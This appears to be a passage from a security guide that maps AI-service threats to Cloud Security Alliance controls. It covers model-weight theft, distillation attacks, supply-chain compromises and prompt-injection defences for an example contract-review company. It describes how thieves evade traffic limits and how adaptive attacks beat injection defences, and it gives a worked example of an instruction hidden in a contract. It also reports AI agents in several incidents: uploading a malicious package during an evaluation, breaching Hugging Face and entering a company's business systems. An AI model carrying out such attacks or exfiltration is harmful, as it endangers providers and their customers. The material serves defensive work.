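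The Cloud Security Alliance mentions poisoning as a scenario for the incident exercises that SEF-04 requires. The contract-review company could pick an old contract, pretend it was poisoned, and time how long its staff take to list every model trained on it.

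## Controls against model theft

An intruder can copy a model's weights from a server, or a customer can imitate the model by distillation, which takes many queries. Burke and colleagues count both as model theft, so a mark against that threat in the AICM may refer to either. The safeguards have little in common. A customer can still query a model stored on encrypted disks, and request limits don't stop an administrator with file access from copying the weights.

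| | Copying the weights | Training an imitation |
|---|---|---|
| What the taker gets | The model itself | A model that gives similar answers, at least on the subjects asked about |
| Way in | Storage, backups, serving machines, staff | The endpoint, through accounts that resemble customers' |
| Service layers | Cloud operations, model | Model, orchestrated services, application |
| Lifecycle stages | Development to retirement, and any archive afterwards | Mainly delivery |
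| Main AICM controls | IAM, CEK and I&S domains, DSP-02 | AIS-08, LOG-15, LOG-16, MDS-06 |
| After discovery | The owner can't recall the copy | The owner can close the accounts, but the copier keeps the answers |

### Who can reach the weights

A provider has to know where the copies of a model's weights are before it can protect them. Training leaves a series of checkpoints, engineers copy some of them for tests, and backup software copies the rest. DCS-07 requires a catalogue of assets, and the Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors of model providers to look for a versioned inventory of weights in a secure registry.

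Several controls restrict access to those copies. IAM-05 limits each person and program to the access their work requires, and IAM-16 applies the same limit to knowledge, including knowledge of a model's design. IAM-10 makes privileged access expire after a set time. IAM-13 requires multi-factor authentication for privileged users and sensitive data, and IAM-08 requires a review of everyone's access at least once a year. Under HRS-06, auditors check that departing employees lose access immediately.

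A company could meet all of these requirements and still have 300 engineers who could copy the model, if their jobs required that access. An auditor will learn more by asking how many people could copy the complete weights without a second person's approval, and how soon anyone would notice.

Staff can also steal secrets other than the weights. An employee could hide a recorder in a meeting room and capture plans or design details without setting off any alarm on the weights. The relevant controls are IAM-16, the physical access logs in LOG-13 and ordinary checks of meeting rooms.

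### Encryption and isolation

CEK-03 requires encryption at rest, in transit and, "where applicable, in-use". Encryption at rest protects the data on a stolen disk or backup. It does much less against an intruder on the machine that runs the model, because that machine has to decrypt the weights to use them. Some processors can keep memory encrypted while they work, but none of the Cloud Security Alliance's 12 audit steps for CEK-03 directly checks for encryption in use. A provider that encrypts its disks well could therefore pass the audit even if the weights are readable in memory.

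The keys that decrypt the model weights need as much protection as the weights file. Under CEK-02, auditors check that model developers don't also run the key systems, so that a developer can't authorise their own decryption. LOG-12 requires a record of how each key is used. If a key that normally decrypts the weights once per release decrypts them on a Sunday night for an unfamiliar program, investigators can start from that record.

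Isolation limits how far an intruder can get from one compromised machine. I&S-03 restricts connections between environments to those with a business justification. I&S-06 separates customers from one another, which for a model host includes separating their fine-tuned models. Development machines need the same isolation as live ones, since the intruders at Fireworks reached incomplete weights through a supplier's development machines.

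The AICM's advice on outbound traffic is easy to miss because it appears under AIS-11, which covers security boundaries for agents. There, the Cloud Security Alliance recommends that model providers isolate their training and fine-tuning environments and "restrict outbound traffic". Neither AIS-11 nor I&S-03 sets a limit on transfer speed or daily volume.

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

A large model's weights are far larger than its answers, so a limit on outbound traffic can slow a thief without affecting customers. A thousand users who each receive 50 tokens a second, at about four bytes a token, need only 0.2 megabytes a second in total.

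The time needed to copy a model is its size divided by the speed of the connection. A terabyte is a million megabytes:

| Outbound speed | Time for one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1,000 megabytes a second | About 17 minutes |
| 10 megabytes a second | About 28 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | About 12 days |

A limit on transfer speed only delays theft. If the security team reviews its traffic logs every Monday, a thief who starts on Tuesday at 10 megabytes a second will finish by Wednesday evening, before the next review. The limit is useful if an alarm sounds after the first 20 gigabytes, which takes about 33 minutes at that speed, and someone on duty can cut the connection. The alarm should track both transfer speed and the total sent to each destination over days or weeks, because a patient thief can stay well below any speed limit.

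The limit also has to apply to the whole environment, because ten machines that may each send 10 megabytes a second can together move a terabyte in under three hours. A thief can also shrink the file by rounding the weights. A terabyte holds 500 billion weights at 16 bits each, and rounding them to 4 bits reduces the file to 250 gigabytes. At 10 megabytes a second, that takes about 7 hours to send. The rounded model usually performs somewhat worse but may still be worth stealing.

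Fine-tuned models can be much easier to steal. Many hosts store a customer's fine-tuned version as a small file of changes, called an adapter, alongside the original model. If the contract-review company's adapter is 200 megabytes, an attacker can copy it out in 20 seconds at 10 megabytes a second. A traffic limit is therefore a poor safeguard for the adapter, and the host has to rely on permissions and access logs. The adapter is also the part most likely to contain traces of customers' contracts.

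Some transfers are legitimate, such as moving a model to another cloud. DCS-03 requires written or cryptographically verifiable authorisation for off-site transfers. Under UEM-11, which covers preventing data loss from staff devices, auditors check how a provider handles exceptions for large exports. An attacker with a stolen account would look for these exceptions, so each one should name a file, a destination and an end date. A disk sent by courier bypasses the network limit. For DCS-05, which covers physical media, the Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to look for encryption, tamper-evident packaging and records of who held the disk.

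Access logs can also help detect model theft, but alerts based on them need some tuning. Backup software may read the whole model every night, so staff would soon ignore an alert on every large read. A new account, an unfamiliar program or a new destination is a better trigger. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines for LOG-13 give the example of someone entering a building after hours shortly before a large data transfer. Either event alone may not be suspicious, and a company will see the connection only if it compares its door records with its network logs.

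### Disposing of a retired model

A retired model can still be worth stealing, and its owner may have stopped monitoring it. DSP-02 requires disposal that leaves data unrecoverable "by any forensic means". Burke and colleagues suggest first checking whether the model or its components can be reused. If not, they recommend secure disposal. For physical media, they suggest demagnetising or shredding the disks.

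A cloud customer can dispose of model weights by encrypting them from the start and destroying the key when they are no longer needed. It can't shred the provider's disks, because they also hold other customers' data. Destroying the key works only if every copy of the weights was encrypted and no copy of the key survives. CEK-18 provides for archived keys and CEK-20 for recovering lost ones, so a key the customer believes it has destroyed may still be in an archive or a backup.

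The contract-review company depends on its model host for this step. IPY-04 requires contracts to include a data deletion policy, and the Cloud Security Alliance recommends specifying the timeline, method and confirmation of deletion. The contract should name the adapter, earlier checkpoints, backups and copies on serving machines, because a host could argue that weights are its own product rather than "customer data".

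### Which attacker does a control stop?

A company can meet IAM-13 with either a six-digit code from a phone app or a hardware key, but the key protects better against phishing. A criminal can collect the code through a fake login page and use it immediately, whereas a hardware key checks the site's address and won't respond to a fake. The Alliance recommends the stronger method for high-risk systems "where possible".

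RAND, a US research organisation, took a different approach in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024). It defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that a system could probably stop:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professionals looking for easy targets.
3. Criminal syndicates and insiders.
4. Standard operations by leading state-level hacking organisations.
5. The top-priority operations of the most capable of those organisations.

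AI developers have since used similar grades in their own policies. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework matched RAND security levels to particular dangerous capabilities. In May 2025, Anthropic adopted stricter security for its Claude Opus 4 model, including limits on outbound traffic. Anthropic said these measures were meant to stop most attackers, but not sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically.

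The top security levels are hard to test. A company can hire people to simulate an attack by a criminal gang for a few weeks, but it can't order a year-long operation by a foreign intelligence service, so a claim to have reached level 5 would rest largely on expert judgement. The levels also concern the theft of model weights, so they do little to stop someone from imitating a model.

The AICM and the levels work well together. The contract-review company could add a column to its spreadsheet for the strongest attacker each safeguard is meant to stop. It probably has to worry more about criminals and disgruntled employees than about foreign intelligence services, unless its customers' contracts involve something like defence equipment. The lowest entry on any complete route to the weights matters most, because an attacker will take that route.

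### What outsiders can learn from answers

The two kinds of theft can overlap. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers recovered real weights through ordinary endpoints. A language model's last layer turns a fairly short list of internal numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The endpoints exposed enough about these scores for the researchers to work out the length of the list and then use linear algebra to recover the layer itself, up to a mathematical transformation they could not determine.

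Extracting one layer of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, cost under $20. The researchers estimated that extracting the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000. They did not get a working copy, because a model has many layers. OpenAI and Google changed their endpoints in response. The useful safeguard here was to return less information with each answer, which a company could do under AIS-08, the control on securing programming interfaces.

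An attacker can train an imitation of a model using only the text of its answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models with up to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the imitations were about as good as ChatGPT. More targeted tests showed that they had picked up its style but closed little of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the collected answers did not cover well. Although these models were small by today's standards, the finding suggests why an attacker would ask very large numbers of questions about a few valuable skills.

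### The 2026 dispute over distillation

Anthropic reported that pattern on 23 February 2026 in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, accusing three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Coding and the use of software tools were among the main targets. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

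Some of the requests attributed to DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which would be good training material. Others had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme. A copier can use those grades to train another model without imitating Claude's prose.

Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China. It reported that the developers used resellers with large networks of accounts, and that one network ran over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers.

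The attribution rests on Anthropic's account of internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. The post does not include the underlying records or any reply from the accused firms. Anthropic competes with those firms and uses the same post to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. Anthropic also asserts that the Chinese developers' progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The number of exchanges can't establish this claim because it doesn't measure how much the answers improved the developers' models.

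Whether this was theft is also disputed. Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins, and Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method that developers routinely use on their own models. Fortune reported the accusation as a breach of "corporate law", but Anthropic's post cites its terms of service and regional restrictions, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) also reports a breach of those terms.

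### Telling a heavy customer from a copier

The AICM has no control devoted to imitation. For AIS-08, the Cloud Security Alliance recommends rate limits and anomaly detection, and says regular testing should help prevent model theft. MDS-06 covers assessing attacks, including extraction. The measures the Alliance lists for hardening a model under MDS-07 include training on adversarial examples and protecting private data, but none are aimed at imitation.

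Account checks make it harder for copiers to open new accounts. Anthropic tightened these checks for educational, security research and start-up accounts, the types it found copiers used most often. The AICM's login controls are less relevant because a fraudulent customer can satisfy them with a strong password and a hardware key.

Rate limits work best against someone with few accounts. Anthropic's figures come to roughly 700 exchanges per account, or only about 23 a day even if every account made all of them in a single month. Some accounts were much more active, since Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges came from hundreds of accounts, which averaged at least several thousand each. But the contract-review company could easily exceed both rates. If it reviews 300 contracts a day with 40 clauses each, it sends 12,000 requests a day.

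Those requests also look suspicious. Anthropic describes the signs of copying as a huge volume of requests in a few areas, heavy repetition and content that is valuable for training. The contract-review service sends the same system prompt thousands of times a day, always about contracts, and may ask the model to explain its reasoning so that a lawyer can check it.

Comparing accounts gives better evidence of model theft. Anthropic noticed identical patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across supposedly unrelated accounts. A legitimate company, by contrast, usually has one contract, one bill and a product the host can inspect.

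Even a good detector will flag many honest customers if copiers are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a host's million accounts belong to copiers. A detector that catches 90% of the copiers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag 900 copiers and 9,990 honest customers, so only about 8% of the flagged accounts will belong to copiers. The host should therefore have someone review each flagged account before closing it. The contract-review company should ask for a warning period and a named contact, since a mistaken suspension would stop its service.

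Detection can also conflict with privacy. LOG-15 and LOG-16 require the content of requests and answers to be logged, while some hosts promise to keep neither. Such a host can still examine each request as it arrives and keep only counts, times and payment details, but it will miss patterns that show up only when someone compares the texts later. Full logs are themselves a target for theft, because they contain millions of questions paired with the model's answers, which an intruder could use to copy the model without opening fraudulent accounts.

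Terms of use give a host grounds to close accounts or go to court, but they deter only people who expect to be identified. They matter more to honest customers, such as the contract-review company. If it trains a smaller model on the host's answers to save money, it will be using the same technique that Anthropic complained about. Before collecting answers for training, the company should read the terms and, if they are unclear, get the host's written permission.

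## Controls against supply-chain weaknesses

When the contract-review company set its scope, it marked MDS-12, the control on open models, as not applicable. Suppose its model host later raises prices, and the engineers propose downloading an open model and running it themselves. The company would then have to do many checks it had left to the host.

### What the service takes from others

Even a small AI service consists mostly of other people's work. The open model comes with a weights file, a configuration file and perhaps some code. To run it, the company needs software libraries, which depend on further libraries, and a container, which packages a program with everything it needs to run. The company might also add a public dataset of labelled clauses to its fine-tuning set. The service runs on rented processors with their own built-in software.

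The weights file goes from the developer to a public hub, then to an engineer's machine, the company's own storage and finally the machine that serves customers. Someone can swap or damage it at any handover. Checking the file at a handover saves the most work, because the receiver can still refuse it. If engineers discover a bad file after fine-tuning, they have to redo the fine-tuning and may have to replace every password the affected machines held.

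Several controls require checks when a model changes hands. MDS-02 requires scans of model files "at each hand over point", and MDS-08 requires a checksum comparison "after any change of hands". MDS-09 requires a signature check whenever a model changes hands or "is loaded from storage", so a service that loads its model 40 times a day has to check the signature 40 times. Each check takes little time, since a computer that reads a gigabyte a second can check a 28-gigabyte file in about half a minute.

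Customers of a hosted model never hold the model file, so they have to rely on the contract, the host's audit report and their own tests of the endpoint.

### What a hash and a signature prove

Comparing hashes shows whether two files are identical, so the result is only as reliable as the reference hash. If the company copies the expected hash from the same web page as the model, an intruder who controls the page can change both. The comparison would then detect little more than a faulty download.

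A digital signature solves this problem with two linked keys. The developer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a model, the developer's software calculates the file's hash and uses the private key to turn it into a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file and came from the private key. An intruder at the hub can replace the model but can't sign the replacement in the developer's name. The company should get the public key from somewhere other than the hub, such as the developer's website, because an intruder could also replace a key stored beside the model.

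A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed the model file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the model is harmless. A developer may unknowingly sign a model that learned a backdoor from poisoned data, and a criminal can sign a malicious model with their own key.

Anyone who steals the developer's private key can also produce valid signatures. For MDS-09, the Cloud Security Alliance therefore tells auditors to check who can use the signing keys and how often the provider replaces them. An old version of a model usually keeps its valid signature after someone finds a flaw in it, so an attacker could offer it to the company as the latest version. The company should therefore check the version number too.

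### One open model, check by check

The engineers choose a model from a public hub, where a stranger has shared an adapted version of a large developer's open model. It has 14 billion weights. At 16 bits per weight, the file is about 28 gigabytes.

MDS-12 comes first because it can rule out a model before anyone downloads it. It requires a process to evaluate the risks of open models and review them periodically. The company should find out who published the model, what data they used, whether the licence allows commercial use and who would fix a flaw. It should also consider that attackers can download the same weights and practise attacks on them without any host noticing.

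The Alliance's audit steps for MDS-12 are written for model providers and mostly concern releasing an open model. They list "weight obfuscation" as a possible safeguard, which is hard to reconcile with publishing the weights. Their check that the publisher gives users clear guidance on secure use is more useful to the company. If this publisher gives none, the company has a reason to choose another model.

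An engineer then downloads the file to an isolated machine that holds no passwords or customer data, and checks its signature and hash. If the stranger didn't sign the adapted model, the engineer can't verify it with the large developer's signature on the original, because adapting the weights changed the file. The engineer can still record a hash of the download to detect later changes.

The next check is the file format (MDS-13). Many models use pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions as well as data. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes model files on public hubs that ran system commands when someone loaded them, without anyone having to prompt the model. Safer formats, such as safetensors, store the weights as plain numbers with labels, but a safe weights file may still come with a separate program, which the company has to review or refuse to run.

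MDS-13 requires secure formats "where applicable", so a company could argue that an old model available only as a pickle file is exempt. Converting the file on the isolated machine or choosing another model would be better. Conversion changes the file's hash, so the engineer has to check the publisher's signature first. The company should then sign the converted file with its own key, and sign the model again after fine-tuning, so that the serving machine can reject any model without the company's signature.

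Scanning (MDS-02) checks for malicious code and other known problems. Sam Washko, who heads one of the AICM's task groups, said on a podcast quoted by ReversingLabs that scanning is probably more important for companies that get models from third parties than for the model provider. ReversingLabs sells supply-chain security software, but Washko's argument is sound because the provider at least knows how it made the model file.

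Scanners can miss malicious models. In February 2025, researchers reported two on Hugging Face, the largest public model hub. heise online's *Hugging Face* reports that two of the hub's scanners found no problem and a third, Picklescan, apparently didn't recognise the file as pickle. According to SC Media's *Hugging Face compromised with malicious AI models*, the files used a different compression format from the one normally used by PyTorch, a common AI library. Hugging Face removed the models, which appeared to be a demonstration of the method.

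A company that fully complied with MDS-02 could have scanned these files and accepted them. Under MDS-13, it could have rejected them without recognising the malicious code, provided it accepted only formats on an approved list. If it had rejected only files that its scanner identified as pickle, it would have repeated the hub's mistake.

The scanner also needs to be isolated. In 2026, during one of Anthropic's evaluations, a Claude model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages. Fifteen systems downloaded it, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs packages to test them for malware. Its scanner ran the code, which stole the company's credentials.

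The following table compares the checks, assuming that the company carries them out properly. The entries are inferences from how each check works.

| Failure | Checks likely to catch it | Checks it would probably pass |
|---|---|---|
| The download damages the file | MDS-08, MDS-09 | MDS-12 |
| An intruder replaces the file at the hub | MDS-09; MDS-08 if the reference hash came from elsewhere | MDS-12 |
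| A criminal publishes a model under a familiar name | MDS-12; MDS-09 if the company knows which key to expect | MDS-08 |
| The file contains code that runs on loading | MDS-13; often MDS-02 | MDS-08, MDS-09 |
| A thief signs a malicious file with the developer's key | MDS-13 or MDS-02 if the file contains code | MDS-09 |
| The weights contain a backdoor | None reliably; adversarial testing may help | MDS-02, MDS-08, MDS-09, MDS-13 |
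| A library needed to run the model contains malware | None of these, because they check models | All of them |

### A compromised library

On 24 March 2026, attackers put credential-stealing code into two releases of LiteLLM, a Python library that lets programs call models from many providers. LiteLLM had over 95 million downloads a month, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* on the Mozilla.ai blog. The malicious package didn't match the project's published source code, so even a careful review of that source would not have revealed the malicious code.

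The malware ran as soon as someone installed it. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the malicious releases had over 119,000 downloads in the 2 hours and 32 minutes between upload and removal. Not every download means a stolen password, since some will have gone to security scanners. But the attack was over too quickly for a weekly review of suppliers to help.

The report also gives a rough measure of how many users had taken the basic precaution of requesting a specific version. PyPI estimates that people and programs normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, or roughly 258,000 times over the period. The 119,000 malicious downloads are about 46% of that, so PyPI concludes that 40–50% of installs fetched the latest version. The rest presumably requested a particular earlier version. These figures don't measure how many users also checked the package's hash or how many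 used signed models.

PyPI recommends a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package an application uses. A list of versions without hashes is not a lock file. A lock file would have kept the malicious releases out unless a developer updated it during those two and a half hours. PyPI therefore also recommends waiting, for example three days, before installing a new release. The wait also delays urgent security fixes, so companies need to exempt them, which some update tools do by default.

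The closest AICM controls are AIS-04, on secure development, and AIS-07, on fixing vulnerabilities. For AIS-07, the Alliance tells auditors to look for tools that monitor open-source components. Such tools mostly compare components with lists of known problems, but PyPI received no reports of the malicious LiteLLM releases for the first 79 minutes. A company that met both controls could still have installed the malware. The contract-review company should add the lock file and the waiting period to its procedures, and an auditor can test them by asking to see the settings.

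PyPI traces the attack to a leaked access token and a compromised copy of Trivy, a program that scans software for vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* dates the compromise of Trivy to 19 March, five days before the attack. A company's list of suppliers should therefore include those that provide its scanners, even though customers never use these tools.

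PyPI accepted the malicious releases because the token was genuine. LiteLLM and telnyx, another library the attackers compromised, have since moved to "Trusted Publishers", a system that replaces long-lived tokens with short-lived ones. It also lets users see whether a release came from the project's usual publishing process. Like a signature, this helps establish where a package came from, but the usual process can still publish bad code.

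### A dataset that ran code

A malicious dataset can compromise the machine that processes it, regardless of what a model learns from it. In July 2026, an intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on one of Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes this to a dataset loader that ran external code and a configuration file with hidden commands. The intruder then collected credentials from that server and reached several internal clusters over a weekend.

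An autonomous AI agent system carried out the whole attack. When Hugging Face published the disclosure on 16 July, it did not know which model was behind the attack. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its models were involved (Fortune, 2026).

TVM-02, on malware, fits this incident better than MDS-02 and MDS-13, which both concern models. For TVM-02, the Alliance tells auditors to check that the provider's policy includes scanning training datasets for malicious content. However, scanning datasets has the same weakness as scanning model files. It is safer not to run code that comes with a dataset or, if the code must be run, to use a machine without useful credentials or connections to other systems.

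Users of the hub also had to consider whether the intruder had changed the models they downloaded. Hugging Face verified that its containers and published packages were clean, but said only that it had found "no evidence of tampering" with public models. If the contract-review company had recorded its model's hash before the attack, it could download the model again and compare the new copy's hash with the recorded one. A match would show that the hub's copy hadn't changed, so the company wouldn't have to rely on Hugging Face's investigation.

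### The bill of materials

After an incident like LiteLLM, a company first has to find out whether it uses the affected component. STA-09 requires a bill of materials for this, which is a list of everything that goes into a service. ReversingLabs describes a version for AI, the machine-learning bill of materials, that covers models as well as software. For the downloaded model, the company could record:

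- its name, version, publisher and licence;
- the original model and the data used to adapt it;
- the file format and the hashes before and after conversion;
- the libraries and container needed to run it.

STA-09 requires the list to be updated at least once a year or after significant changes. A yearly list would help little against an attack that lasts less than three hours. The company should have its release software generate a new list with each release and keep the old ones, so that an engineer can search them for both malicious LiteLLM versions in about a minute.

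The list also has to cover software that staff install outside the finished product. An engineer may have briefly tried LiteLLM on a laptop, and installing it was enough to expose every password stored there. The bill of materials for the contract-review service wouldn't include that installation, so the company would also have to search its staff's machines.

Even a complete component list can't reveal a bad component by itself, but it becomes useful once someone else discovers the problem. On the morning of the attack, a malicious LiteLLM release would have appeared on the list with the expected name, a normal version number and the usual source.

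The Alliance's audit steps for STA-09 are very broad. They include training pipelines, network resources, response times and accuracy scores, much of which belongs in a model card or service description. A small company should start with the components it would need to find in an emergency.

### Reviewing suppliers

The STA domain has several controls on suppliers themselves. STA-10 requires periodic reviews of supply-chain risks, and STA-16 requires security assessments based on those risks. STA-12 and STA-15 require annual reviews of suppliers' contracts and IT governance policies. For a company with 20 employees, it makes sense to rank suppliers by the harm they could cause and to give more attention to the cloud provider and the payroll service than to the firm that prints the company's brochures.

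STA-14 requires the company to have policies that make every service provider in the supply chain meet its security requirements. This is difficult with open-source software because its maintainers usually have no contract with its users. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* recommends OpenSSF Scorecard, a free tool that rates projects on signs of good practice such as signed releases and active maintainers. Anthropic also recommends asking commercial vendors how they are preparing for faster attacks.

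On 26 October 2026, Cathedral, a security start-up a few months old, disclosed that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that the agents got in through third-party software for sales, human resources and IT. By Cathedral's account, they reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

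Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of systems, but said customer conversations, source code and model weights were not exposed. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*, also reports that Cathedral got in through third-party software.

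Both companies accept that outsiders got in through vendors' software, but they disagree about how serious the intrusion was and how Cathedral conducted it. Anthropic says that Cathedral overstated the national security implications and didn't disclose all of its testing. Cathedral says that it accessed as little data as possible, in line with good research practice. The 12-hour figure may also leave out earlier failures. Anthropic says that Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to a vendor's, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*. Each side has an interest in its version, because Cathedral sells its services to government agencies and Anthropic has customers to reassure.

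The relevant controls are the supplier inventory (STA-08), supplier assessments (STA-16) and limits on what each program can reach (IAM-05 and I&S-03). Chowdhary reports that neither the vendors nor the flaws have been named, so outsiders can't tell which of these controls failed, if any. Model scans, hashes and signatures would have made no difference, because the agents didn't need to touch a model, and a bill of materials for Claude wouldn't necessarily list the human resources software.

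The incident exposes a weakness in the Alliance's advice on STA-08. The control requires an inventory of "all supply chain relationships", but the first audit step for model providers mentions only third parties involved in developing, training, deploying and maintaining models. An auditor who followed that step literally could approve an inventory that left out the kind of software Cathedral used. The contract-review company should include its email, payroll and sales software in its inventory and check what each can access.

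Even a full inventory of direct suppliers may miss weaknesses further up the supply chain. Tom's Hardware reports that unauthorised access to Claude Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model, resulted from a breach at Mercor, a contractor that handles data for AI developers, and that the Mercor breach stemmed from LiteLLM. The full chain therefore runs from Trivy through LiteLLM and Mercor to Anthropic. Tom's Hardware also mentions an allegation that one of LiteLLM's own suppliers gave it fake security credentials. PyPI's explanation of the LiteLLM compromise, a leaked token, is more specific and better supported, but a buyer should still confirm a supplier's certificate with the body that issued it.

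A small company can't assess three levels of suppliers, so it depends on each one to pass on news of breaches. SEF-08 requires organisations to report "material" breaches, including relevant ones in the supply chain, as their service agreements and the law require. If the agreement doesn't mention a supplier's own suppliers, the company may not be told about their breaches. The contract-review company should ask for notice within a fixed time, such as 24 hours, whenever a breach at any level may have exposed its data or credentials.

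## Controls for threats to the running service

Even with clean training data and verified software, the contract-review service processes documents from people who may want to manipulate it. It also holds confidential text, sends files through a plugin and depends on a model that sometimes fails. The next table lists the main layers, roles and controls for each threat. The entries are inferences from the controls' wording and the Alliance's guidelines.

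| Threat | Service layers | Responsible roles | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Application, orchestrated services, model | Application provider for filters and markers; model provider for hardening | AIS-09, AIS-15, MDS-06, MDS-07 |
| Disclosure of sensitive data | Application, orchestrated services, model | Application and orchestrated service providers | AIS-10, AIS-14, LOG-08 |
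| Unsafe plugins | Application, orchestrated services | Whoever connects the plugin | AIS-13 |
| Agents that exceed their authority | Application, orchestrated services | Application provider | AIS-11, IAM-05, LOG-14 |
| Denial of service | All four | Cloud provider for network floods; model host for the endpoint; application provider for its own users | AIS-08, I&S-09 |
| Model failure | Model, application | Model provider; application provider for fallbacks | MDS-10, MDS-11, AIS-10 |

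### Telling instructions from data

A language model receives the system prompt, the user's request and the contract as one stream of text. Developers train it to give some parts priority, but nothing guarantees that it won't follow a sentence in the contract as an instruction.

AIS-15 requires mechanisms that let the model "clearly distinguish user-provided input instructions from data and system instructions". The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) lists methods such as putting markers around each kind of text, tagging its source and using standard templates. The contract-review company could put every contract between two markers and state in the system prompt that anything between them is only material to review.

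An attacker can put a fake end-of-document marker in a contract and follow it with text that resembles the company's instructions. The company can make this harder by generating a random marker for each request, but the model may still follow a sentence that it correctly identifies as part of the contract.

The other common defence is filtering, which AIS-09 covers for model inputs and AIS-10 for outputs. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors of model providers to check that input filters cover attacks in several languages, in images and in odd strings of characters. For application providers, its examples are older web attacks such as SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a form. A company could follow those examples and never test for instructions hidden in a contract. But the same guidelines also include checks on all input sources, so the company should also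 filter retrieved clauses and whatever a plugin returns.

A filter that flags commands will flag many legitimate contracts, because contracts are full of commands such as "the supplier shall send notice within ten days".

The model provider can also make the model more resistant to attack. MDS-06 requires assessing the attacks specific to each model, and MDS-07 requires hardening the model against the relevant ones. Auditors check that the provider ranks attacks by feasibility, impact and likelihood, tests the most serious, and documents any loss of performance from hardening. The contract-review company should ask for test results on its fine-tuned version.

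### How well the defences work

Many published defences do well against a fixed list of attacks but badly once the attacker adapts. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises two studies from 2025. In one, attackers got past all eight defences, with success rates above 50%. In the other, they got past twelve, with success rates above 90%. Those twelve had previously kept attack success rates near 0%, according to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026).

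Attackers in such tests often get more feedback than real attackers would. The other party to a contract usually sees neither the service's answer nor its filters. However, that party could open an account and practise attacks, so the company shouldn't rely on secrecy. It can at least avoid explaining its rejections. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers refined their attempts using feedback that included the defences' explanations.

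Prompt injection was still an unsolved problem in November 2026. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* describes a group of AI agents that share notes while searching for effective wording, and reports that the resulting attacks still succeed against frontier models. It also reports that Siren, the only reproducible open-source adaptive attacker, rarely succeeded even against the previous generation of models. A company's service could therefore do well in tests that use only Siren and still be vulnerable to stronger attacks.

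*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 adaptive attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With their default safety settings, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all revealed every secret the researchers had planted. The only defence that did not fail was ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it. It allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

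If those attacks were independent and typical, zero leaks in 15,000 would mean a true leak rate below about 0.02%, with 95% confidence. But planted secrets are an easy case, because a program can search each answer for their exact text. The contract-review company can't list every confidential sentence in advance, though it can use the same kind of check for narrower things, such as passwords, other customers' names and unfamiliar web addresses.

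Another approach limits what the model can do. Progent, an open-source program, checks an agent's use of tools against permissions outside the model. Its developers reported that adaptive attacks succeeded about 0.5–4.2% of the time and that the agent remained useful, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026). LaunchSafe Research repeated the test for that paper with a weaker open model, and attacks again succeeded less often with Progent on. Weak models complicate such tests because an agent that can't carry out the attacker's task will look safe.

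Even a 4.2% success rate is high if an attacker can keep trying. If attempts were independent, the attacker would have a 58% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 tries.

### One hidden instruction in a contract

Suppose the other party's draft contains a line of white text on a white background. It tells the model to rate the limit on damages as low risk and to send the customer's preferred clauses to an outside address. Several controls could stop it:

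| Point in the service | Control | How it could stop the instruction | How the instruction could get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | AIS-09 | The gateway compares the visible text with the text in the file and rejects hidden lines | The attacker uses ordinary type on page 60 |
| Building the request | AIS-15 | Markers label the contract as material to review | The model follows the instruction anyway |
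| Model | MDS-06, MDS-07 | The host has trained the model to ignore such instructions | The wording differs from anything the host tested |
| Answer | AIS-10 | Code blocks an answer that contains an unfamiliar address | A false "low risk" rating looks like any other |
| Plugin | AIS-11, AIS-13 | The plugin sends files only to addresses a lawyer entered, and only after approval | The lawyer approves without looking |
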